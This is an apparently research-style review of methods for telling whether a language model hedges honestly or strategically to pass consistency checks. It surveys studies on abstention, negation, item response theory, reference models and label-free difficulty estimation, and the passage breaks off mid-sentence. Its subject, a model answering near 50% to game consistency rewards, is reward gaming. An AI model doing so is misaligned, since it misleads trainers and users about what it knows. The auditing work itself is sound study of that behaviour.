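Hedging can also change as a side effect of training for something else. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on long worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meanwhile, a measure of internal confidence based on the model's activations and token probabilities rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The fine-tuned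 model had learned to sound hesitant by imitating hesitant text, without any reward for consistency. (These scores cover the whole reasoning process, so they don't show how often the model hedged its final answers.)

Gani and colleagues also found that how closely a model's decisiveness tracks its confidence depends on how one measures confidence. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only at 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling. When Terranova and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement between samples, then verbal hedges, and finally percentages that the models stated themselves. Models apparently lose some information about their uncertainty when they put it into words.

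Hedging that only weakly tracks question difficulty is therefore common, and finding it in a model is not evidence of strategic hedging. The hedges would also have to cluster on questions that trainers are likely to check, and that could happen for several reasons that don't involve strategy.

### Honest reasons for hedging on checkable questions

Questions that are easy to check for consistency tend to be closed, often with only "yes" and "no" as possible answers, and models may abstain much more on such questions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that all had a correct answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it on 34.5% of the true-or-false questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.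 They chose it on only about 2% of the multiple-choice questions.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular", the models chose "Triangular" about as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model's output described using a random word like this as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Difficulty explains part of this behavior. The models abstained more on problems that needed more reasoning steps, but the rate still exceeded 20% for some problems with only one to three steps. When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right, compared with about 79% on the full set. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions and abstained anyway, but that is too strong, because guessing alone would get half of them right. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, a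 score of 66% means that it knew about a third of the answers and may have abstained on the rest because it didn't know them.

The comparison between question types also has a weakness, because the true-or-false questions came from two logic datasets in which "Unknown" is sometimes the correct label, while most of the multiple-choice questions tested knowledge. The models may have been responding to the logical task rather than to the closed format. However, they chose "Unknown" only 3.6% to 7.4% of the time on LogiQA, a multiple-choice set that tests logic, so the logical task is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

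Closed questions are sometimes easier than open ones. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested five models on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, and they answered 93% to 97% of the questions correctly when they could choose from four options. Without the options, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 60% correctly, and Llama 3.3 answered 37%. On questions like these, a model that hedged honestly would hedge less in the closed format.

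Negation is a second possible cause. Many consistency checks include a negated question, and models handle negation badly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not", and recorded which of two possible next words each model rated more likely. The models rated the right word more likely in 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar drop in hallucination detection. On one test set, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 69% to 47% when the text was negated.

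Those models are fairly old and small, but newer ones also struggle. When Yoon and colleagues negated questions that a model had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60%. The more confident the tested models had been in their original answer, the more likely they were to repeat it.

None of these three studies measured hedging, and most of the mistakes they report are definite answers. Negation would cause honest hedges only if a model could detect that it was unreliable on negated questions, and the finding about confident answers suggests that it often can't. If it could, it should hedge mainly on the negated question in each pair. Strategic hedging should affect both questions, at least for probabilities, because answering 50% to one and 10% to the other still fails the check.

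Hedging also varies by topic. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removes answers from a shared pool, leaving some questions with no correct answer, so the model should abstain. The strongest model answered instead of abstaining on 17% of these questions in a reading-comprehension set, 38% in a graduate-level science set and 54% in a set of medical questions with images. Listing "none" as an option reduced these errors in every model, but ten of the eleven also abstained more often on questions that did have a correct answer.

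Models may also pick up hedging from the texts they are trained on. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in academic journals. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Forecasting questions are often about politics and society, so a model that imitated its sources would hedge more on them even if its training had never included a consistency check.

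Finally, small changes to a prompt can have a large effect on how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41 percentage points if the user insisted on a claim and asked the model to confirm it. Qwen3.5's rate rose by 21 points, and Gemma's hardly changed. The increase may come as much from the request for confirmation as from the pressure, since a model that can't confirm a claim may say so. Yes-or-no questions are often requests for confirmation too, so they could also produce more abstentions.

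### Consistency and accuracy across forecasters

If some forecasters achieved consistency by hedging, the most consistent forecasters would not necessarily be the most accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes most of the simple consistency checks, but its Brier score is 0.25, which is poor.

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy for forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions written by a language model from news articles. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between average violation on the paper's betting-market measure and Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a high positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

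| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |

Always answering 50% fails the checks in the first three rows, which include the two best predictors of accuracy, Cond and CondCond. On the news questions, the average correlation is 0.70 for these three checks and 0.03 for the other seven. On the forecasting-site questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41. Negation, the easiest check to generate, has a correlation of 0.60 on one dataset and −0.36 on the other.

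We would expect this if some forecasters had passed the simpler checks by staying near 50%, but it's weak evidence that they did. Cond and CondCond require a forecaster to multiply probabilities correctly, so they may just be better tests of general ability. Hedging also doesn't easily account for the And check, which a constant 50% passes but which still predicted Brier scores fairly well on both datasets. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

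One system asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. This reduced violations on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably reduce them on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters therefore doesn't mean that making any one of them more consistent will improve its forecasts.

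More recent agents show a stronger relationship on a broader measure. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, compares nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. FutureSearch says frontier agents rarely fail the simple logical checks, so it looks for forecasts that are implausible together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts break no law of probability, but they imply that if Russia did invade another European country, the chance of it invading Austria would be about 88%.

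A reviewing model finds and repairs these cases, and FutureSearch measures inconsistency by how far the repairs move the forecasts. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the smallest changes, averaging 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the largest, averaging 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The repairs also improved every agent's Brier score, although only four of the gains were statistically significant.

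With nine agents, a rough 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. Even that is too narrow, because it treats the agents as independent when several share an underlying model. The measure also depends on the reviewing model's judgment of what is plausible, so an agent may score well partly because it shares the reviewer's sound view of the world. FutureSearch acknowledges that an agent could look consistent by answering 50% to everything, and relies on the individual forecasts being reasonable.

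Neither comparison suggests that current forecasters are consistent mainly because they hedge. But neither measured how often they hedged, and a forecaster could be accurate overall while hedging needlessly on a few kinds of question.

### Why exposure remains unknown

Developers mostly don't disclose how they train released models, and outsiders usually can't tell from published weights which questions the training included or whether it rewarded consistency. We therefore don't know how exposed any question in the studies above was to consistency checks, and can't be certain that the baseline models were trained without rewards for consistency.

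Guessing from a question's form how often it is checked for consistency is risky, because form can also affect hedging directly. Ling and colleagues found abstention rates of 34.5% on true-or-false questions and 2% on multiple-choice ones. By comparing versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B, they traced the effect of form mainly to supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. An auditor who assumed that trainers check true-or-false questions far more often could have mistaken the difference in rates for strong evidence of strategic hedging.

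Knowing a model's exposure to consistency checks would help auditors, but it wouldn't be enough, because a model could also learn from those checks that it really is unreliable on some kinds of question. Auditors would still need to know how difficult the questions are for the model, which they can measure from outside when the right answers are known.

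## Estimating difficulty when the right answers are known

An auditor can estimate how hard a question is for the audited model from how often it answers wrongly, but only if the model commits to an answer instead of hedging. Ling and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the option to abstain. The model's training may still have changed how it responds to checkable questions, even when it is forced to answer, so an auditor needs an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on that model.

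### What makes an estimate independent

An independent estimate of difficulty has to meet four conditions. First, it cannot be computed from the audited model's answers after training. This excludes the model's stated confidence, its abstention rate and its own ratings of how hard questions are.

The second is that the estimate's errors are unrelated to exposure. Random errors only make the comparison between checkable questions and others less precise, but errors that depend on a question's form can bias it. If an estimate makes yes-or-no questions look easier than they are, an honest model will seem to hedge on them too often.

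Third, the estimate must be for the exact wording the model saw. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on groups of four simple prompts that shared a logic but differed in details such as names or layout. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced 11 in 324. Translation also changes difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of only about 0.5 between the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. A question and its negation therefore need separate estimates, especially since models handle negation badly.

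The last condition is that the estimate reflects what is hard for models like the audited one. Estimates based on people often fail here.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of which questions each test-taker answered correctly. Researchers now apply it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker.

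In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability a and each question has a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

Suppose three reference models, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1, each answer each of two questions ten times. The easier question is how many seats the US Senate has, and the harder one is how many women sat in it in 2023. The table compares invented results with the formula's predictions for difficulties of −1 and 1.

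| Reference model | Ability | Easier question: right out of 10 | Predicted if b = −1 | Harder question: right out of 10 | Predicted if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Middling | 0 | 7 | 7.3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Strong | 1 | 9 | 8.8 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Total | | 21 | 21.1 | 9 | 8.9 |

The best-fitting difficulty for a question is the one that makes the predicted total equal the observed total. Here those difficulties are almost exactly −1 for the easier question and 1 for the harder one. If the audited model has an ability of 0.5, the formula predicts it will get the easier question wrong 18% of the time and the harder one 62% of the time.

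An auditor can match questions by difficulty without knowing the audited model's ability, because that ability is the same for every question. According to the formula, any two questions with the same b are equally hard for the model, so the difficulty estimate can come entirely from the reference models.

In practice the reference models' abilities are unknown too, and software estimates abilities and difficulties together. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and separate fits would produce scales with no common zero. An auditor should therefore fit checkable and other questions together, using the same reference models for both.

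Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that a question's difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, as well as on the failure rate. With the one-parameter formula, ranking questions by difficulty, b, gives the same order as ranking them by failure rate if every model answers every question equally often. The two rankings can differ only if different models answer different questions. Suppose the weak and middling models try one question and together get half their attempts right, while the middling and strong models do the same on another. Both questions have a failure rate of 50%, but their difficulties are −0.5 and 0.5.

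Guessing is a more serious problem for this comparison. Suppose a reference model knows the answers to 40% of the questions in each of two sets, one short-answer and one yes-or-no, and guesses the rest. It will get about 40% of the short-answer questions right, but about 70% of the yes-or-no questions. The basic formula would then make the yes-or-no questions look about 1.25 units easier. An honest model that hedges whenever it would have to guess would hedge on 60% of both sets, and its hedges on the yes-or-no questions would wrongly look excessive. Consistency checks use yes-or-no questions most often, so the error is related to exposure.

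For multiple-choice questions, Sun and colleagues add a floor g, the chance of guessing correctly:

P(right) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(b − a)).

For a yes-or-no question, g is 0.5, so no value of b can fit a question that models answer worse than chance, as they may if the wording is misleading.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination for each question, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses it to choose questions suited to the model under test. However, when Sun and colleagues compared the two versions using a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, the one-parameter version did better on 21 of 25 benchmarks.

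All of these versions place questions on a single scale, but models can have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) also gives each model and question a position in a shared space, and a model is more likely to answer a question correctly the closer the two are. An audited model that is unusually weak at negation, for example, would do worse on negated questions than a single scale predicts, and might honestly hedge on them more.

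### Difficulty measured on thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied the one-parameter version to public results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They wanted to know whether training on easy questions helps models with hard ones, and the reverse, so they needed a measure of difficulty that didn't rely on human opinion. Their six main datasets contain 21,851 questions, from 756 in the smallest to 12,032 in the largest. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered the questions in each dataset. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for each dataset, then sorted its questions by difficulty into ten equal groups.

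The researchers validated the estimates with two Qwen3 models that had not contributed to them. Both models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. The researchers also repeated the estimates with random subsets of the original models. Even with a quarter of those models, the new rankings correlated with the original rankings at 0.998 or higher.

The Qwen3 result matters more to an auditor because it suggests that the estimates apply to models outside the original pool. The test is coarse, though, because it compares averages over tenths of a dataset rather than individual questions. The near-perfect agreement between subsets mainly shows that the estimates contain little random noise. Each subset still had over 1,000 models from the same leaderboard, so any peculiarity those models share would appear in every subset.

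A question with a wrong answer key also looks hard, because good models keep missing it. Kordi and colleagues therefore read samples from the hardest groups. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they found five mislabeled questions, less than 4% of the group.

They also tried adding parameters for discrimination, guessing and a ceiling on accuracy, but rejected the results as unstable. With all three included, questions that no model could answer ended up near the middle of the difficulty scale. More than one of these parameters can account for the same poor performance. An auditor who needs to correct for guessing should probably fix the floor on accuracy at the chance level rather than estimate it from the data.

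The model-based estimates correlated weakly with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the type of thinking required, with most rank correlations below 0.3 in size. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. The leaderboard uses only the hardest level of MATH, and this narrow range may have weakened the correlation. Answer length correlated with difficulty at 0.56 in MATH but −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

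The hardest tenth of one dataset included a third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The easiest tenth included an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do.

### Human solvers and expert ratings

The error rates of human solvers clearly meet the first condition, because people haven't had the audited model's training. But a question's difficulty for people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for models.

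Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 simple questions without tools. The people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on questions about images (84%). The 18 models showed the opposite pattern, with 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64.

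That correlation probably exaggerates the mismatch on ordinary questions. The study includes only questions that at least one model had failed, and the models' scores come from a smaller set than the human scores. Many of the questions also required reading an image, which questions in consistency checks typically don't.

Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared three language models with the human players of a Japanese quiz game on 3,968 of its text questions, grouped by the kind of answer required (*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*). The table shows the results for two of the models and the players.

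| Correct answer | GPT-4o | Sarashina2 70B | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own Wikipedia article | 96.6% | 93.8% | 41.9% |
| Has no Wikipedia entry | 87.3% | 81.6% | 40.5% |
| Is a number | 92.2% | 83.7% | 39.7% |
| All questions | 95.0% | 91.8% | 41.6% |

The models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while the players' results barely changed. On questions with numerical answers, Sarashina2's error rate was 16.3%, about double its overall rate of 8.2%, while the players' error rate was 60.3%, compared with 58.4% overall. The models' and players' absolute scores aren't comparable, because players could buzz in before hearing the whole question.

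Forecasting questions often ask whether a quantity will pass a threshold, which makes them easy to negate. If models find numbers harder than people do, matching questions by human error rates would underestimate how hard the numerical ones are for the model. An auditor could then mistake the model's honest hedges on those questions for strategic ones.

Questions that are hard for people are sometimes hard for models too. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, most models did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong, and 46.8% of those for which all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles for which all three were wrong. Human error rates may be a rough guide to difficulty for weaker models on some language tasks, but they would badly overestimate how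 hard these puzzles are for the strongest models.

Expert ratings are cheaper than testing many people, but they add another source of error. Hoyl's *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) notes that experts rate difficulty inconsistently and that questions often turn out easier or harder for students than expected. Even an expert who predicted students' results perfectly would be measuring difficulty for students, not for models. On the science questions that Kordi and colleagues examined, expert ratings correlated only weakly with difficulty for models.

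### Difficulty judged from the text

A language model can also read a question and rate its difficulty, which requires no test-takers. Education researchers have tested this method extensively because exam boards would like to avoid expensive trials, but the results are mostly discouraging.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked over 20 models to rate the difficulty of questions from medical, English-language and US college admission exams, with the correct answers provided, and compared the ratings with difficulty measured on real students. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on the mathematics questions. More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

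Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found much the same with 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam. Even with the best prompt for each of ten models, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. All ten models also rated the questions too easy on average. Matching in an audit depends only on relative difficulty, so this shift would do no harm if it were the same for every question, but the weak rankings are a problem.

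Some models rarely recognize hard questions. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5 labeled 57% of the hard questions easy, 43% medium and none hard, while GPT-5.4 correctly labeled fewer than 5% of them. The best prompted model, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement score of 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on questions of known difficulty, scored slightly higher, at 0.625.

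These studies tested how well the ratings predicted difficulty for students, so a poor score doesn't prove that they would fail to predict difficulty for models. But there is little evidence that they would succeed. Li and colleagues also tested whether models' ratings predicted which questions the models themselves would get wrong, and the results were close to chance. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with graduate economics problems, the correlation between models' difficulty ratings and their own accuracy was only −0.185. It is negative, as expected if harder problems lower accuracy, but too weak for matching individual questions by difficulty.

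A judge's difficulty ratings can also depend on the form of a question. If it rates all yes-or-no questions as easy, its errors will be related to exposure, and using several judges won't help if they all make the same error. Li and colleagues found that models' ratings agreed more with each other than with students' results, so agreement between judges is not good evidence that their ratings are right.

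### Simulated students

Researchers can estimate how hard a question is by having a model answer it as students of different abilities would, then calculating difficulty from the simulated answers, instead of asking the model directly. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Take Out Your Calculators* with 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a US national assessment. Ten open models played students in grades 4, 8 and 12 at four skill levels, in simulated classes of up to 300.

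The simulations predicted difficulty far better than direct ratings did. When the researchers combined their best models, the simulated success rates correlated with real ones at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in the three grades. When they asked models directly what percentage of students would succeed, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14.

Models that were better at mathematics were often worse at simulating students. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% of the questions correctly when not playing a role but simulated students relatively poorly, while several weaker Gemma models did well. A model that solves a problem easily may struggle to reproduce the errors of students who can't solve it.

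Other tests of role-play were less successful. Li and colleagues asked models to adopt different levels of proficiency when rating questions, and found that no single role had a consistent effect. Averaging over all the roles raised the mean correlation with student difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35. Wang and colleagues found mixed and mostly small effects, although asking GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its agreement score from 0.136 to 0.433.

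Hoyl instead trained a neural network on about 70% of 251,851 real answers from 1,875 students in Chile, keeping the rest for validation and testing. The network predicted how each student would answer new mathematics questions, and the difficulties calculated from its predictions correlated with the real ones at about 0.78. This method requires a large record of real answers from the same population, which may not exist for the questions in an audit.

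Simulated students fail the fourth condition for the same reason as human solvers. Even a perfect simulation would show an auditor only what students find hard. A simulation can also predict how many students will err without making the same errors. In the study by Acquaye and colleagues, the most popular wrong option among simulated students matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% expected by chance.

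When the right answers are known, an auditor can estimate difficulty by giving the questions to other language models and marking their answers, so simulation is also unnecessary.

### Choosing reference models

The reference models should not have been trained on the same consistency checks as the audited model. If they were, they may hedge on the same questions and make those questions look hard. Suppose a reference model would get 80% of a group of checkable questions right, but has learned to hedge on 30% of them whether or not it knows the answer. If the auditor counts hedges as errors, the model's score falls to 56%, and the questions look more than one unit harder than they are. The auditor would then mistake the audited model's strategic hedging for honest hedging.

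If reference models hedge honestly, leaving their hedges out of the calculation makes hard questions look easy, because the models answer mainly the questions they know. It is better to require an answer every time and correct for guessing. Refusals also need care, because they differ between developers. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on their strictest reliability measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. None of the OpenAI or Google models refused.

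Reference models should also be close enough in ability to the audited model to fail some questions. A model whose ability is four units above a question's difficulty will answer it wrongly less than 2% of the time. Ten attempts will usually produce no errors, so the auditor can't distinguish that question from a much easier one. Sun and colleagues measure how informative a success rate p is by 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 at 50% but only about 0.12 at 97% or 3%, so models that fail almost every question are just as uninformative.

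Sun and colleagues chose 12 models of widely varying ability, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and sampled up to 32 answers per question from each. When they removed one model at a time and estimated difficulty again, the correlation with the original estimates averaged at least 0.97 on every benchmark and never fell below about 0.91. A dozen models may therefore be enough for stable estimates, which makes the method practical for an audit. But removing one model doesn't show how well the rest would predict the errors of a much stronger one. To audit a frontier model, an auditor would need several reference models near the frontier.

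Similar models provide less evidence than the same number of dissimilar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so among accurate models. This correlation helps an auditor because questions that are hard for the reference models are likely to be hard for the audited model too. But five models from one developer may share a weakness or undisclosed training on consistency.

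The best reference might be a copy of the audited model saved before its consistency training began. It would have similar ability and nearly the same knowledge, although later training on other tasks could have changed which questions are hard for the audited model. Normally only the developer has such a copy. Outside auditors have to rely on open models with well-documented training, or on models from several developers, hoping the developers didn't all use the same checks.

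Auditors can test a set of reference models before relying on it by leaving out each model in turn, estimating difficulty from the others, and comparing the predicted errors with the omitted model's actual errors. If the estimates predict too few errors on checkable questions but are accurate on the rest, they would make honest hedging look strategic.

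## Estimating difficulty when nobody knows the answers

Consistency checks are most useful on questions that nobody can grade yet, such as forecasts for 2035. Item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of those questions because it requires graded answers. An auditor therefore needs a substitute for error rates, and the most obvious one is misleading.

### The audited model's own spread

The easiest way to estimate difficulty without known answers is to ask the audited model the same question several times, or in several wordings, and treat widely varying answers as a sign of difficulty. But the paraphrase check measures variation between wordings, so training on that check rewards the model for reducing that variation.

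Suppose that before such training, a model gives 5%, 10%, 20% and 35% to four wordings of the question about a female majority in the Senate in 2035. The spread of 30 percentage points suggests that the question is hard for the model. After training, it gives 50% to all four, so the spread is zero, although the model has no more information about the Senate than before. An auditor who takes a small spread to mean that a question is easy would judge this hedge needless and therefore strategic, even if it were honest.

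The auditor could instead treat any answer near 50% as doubt. The Senate forecast would then correctly count as hard. But if training has also taught the model to answer 50% when asked whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, that question would count as equally hard, and the auditor would mistake a strategic hedge for an honest one. The two readings bias the comparison in opposite directions, so choosing between them could decide the audit's result.

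In ordinary models, agreement between a model's own answers is some evidence of whether they are right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this "consistency hypothesis" in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They sampled 30 answers to each question and scored each answer by how many words it shared, on average, with the other 29. This score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 on two question-answering datasets and 0.74 to 0.76 on a set of database queries.

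The relationship was weaker in a model fine-tuned to write database queries than in one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make a model's wrong answers less varied. The two models had different origins, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference. A reward for consistency could plausibly also make wrong answers less varied.

A model can also answer consistently and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. Across models and datasets, the rank correlation between self-agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59.

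Using a copy of the model saved before its consistency training would avoid the circularity but not the confident errors. Auditors without such a copy need another source of evidence.

### Inferring difficulty from unlabelled answers

Researchers who pay strangers to label photographs have a similar problem, since they don't know the right labels or which raters to trust. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) proposed GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), a method that estimates the right answers, the raters' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using only the raters' answers. The raters can be people or programs.

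For a question with two possible answers, GLAD assumes that

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and 1/β is the question's difficulty. As β falls towards zero, the question gets harder and every rater's chance of being right approaches 50%.

The method alternates between two steps. The first holds the abilities and difficulties fixed and estimates the answers. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the log odds of "yes" are β times the difference between the total ability of the raters who said "yes" and the total ability of those who said "no". For example, if three models with abilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 answer a question with β = 1, and only the strongest says "yes", the log odds are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. "Yes" then has a probability of 62%, even though two of the three models said "no".

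The second step holds those probabilities fixed and adjusts everything else. It raises the ability estimates of models that tend to match the probable answers, and the difficulty estimates of questions that divide able models. GLAD then repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In an audit, the reference models would be the raters.

The answers alone can't show whether most raters are right. If we reverse the sign of every ability and swap every inferred answer, the formula fits the data equally well. To choose between these two solutions, GLAD assumes in advance that raters usually do better than chance. If all the reference models give the same answer, raising β always improves the fit, so GLAD rates the question about as easy as its priors allow, even when that answer is wrong.

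Tests of GLAD have mostly checked whether it finds the right answers. When Whitehill and colleagues had online workers classify 160 photographs of smiles, its answers matched those of experts 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a majority vote. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tested the difficulty estimates from related methods in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. They fitted item response models to six sets of human annotations, once with the right answers and once without, and compared the results. Without the answers, the models recovered the annotators' abilities well on five of the six sets, but recovered difficulty, which an auditor needs, less precisely and less consistently.

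Wullschleger and colleagues also object that β in GLAD acts as a question's discrimination rather than its difficulty. They prefer the usual formula, which subtracts difficulty from ability. *LADDER* (2026), a study of how well language models assess themselves, uses a variant of GLAD with that subtraction, but assigns one difficulty to each subject area instead of each question.

Other researchers have adapted these methods to language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD for studies in which several models classify the same texts. Robertson's *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) fitted abilities and difficulties to summaries, translations and peer reviews with no answer key. The scores came from a judge model that was used to predict whether two responses had the same author. A "difficult" item is therefore one on which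 the systems are hard to tell apart, even if they all handled it well.

### Disagreement among models

A simpler approach is to count how often unrelated models disagree. If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because models share training data and can share mistakes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on software tasks, draws the same distinction.

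Raw disagreement rates also depend on the form of the question. Suppose two reference models can answer the same 40% of questions and guess independently on the rest. On yes-or-no questions, half of their guesses match, so they disagree 30% of the time. On open-ended questions with many plausible answers, their guesses almost never match, so they disagree about 60% of the time. The open-ended questions look twice as hard, even though the models can answer the same share of both kinds. Guessing biases error rates in the same way.

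Dividing each disagreement rate by the rate expected from pure guessing corrects the comparison in this example. Guessing would produce disagreement 50% of the time on the yes-or-no questions and nearly 100% of the time on the open-ended ones, so both groups have an adjusted rate of about 60%. Real open-ended answers are harder to compare, because two good answers may make different points.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, by Gorbett and Jana (2026), avoids comparing two finished answers. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). If the answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the second model's surprise is

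exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T].

For a one-token answer, this measure is 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives that answer. An answer with a probability of 80% scores 1.25, and one with a probability of 5% scores 20. On MMLU, the measure predicted the first model's errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. An auditor would have to apply the measure to two reference models, because applying it to the audited model's hedges would only measure how surprising the words "it is unclear" were.

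### Shared blind spots

Methods that combine several models' answers usually assume that the models' errors are independent after accounting for the question's difficulty. Under this assumption, if ten models with α = 1 all answer "yes" to a question with β = 1, GLAD's log odds are 10, a probability above 99.99%. If the ten answers carried only as much information as two independent ones, the probability would be 88%.

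Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this overlap in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept it is

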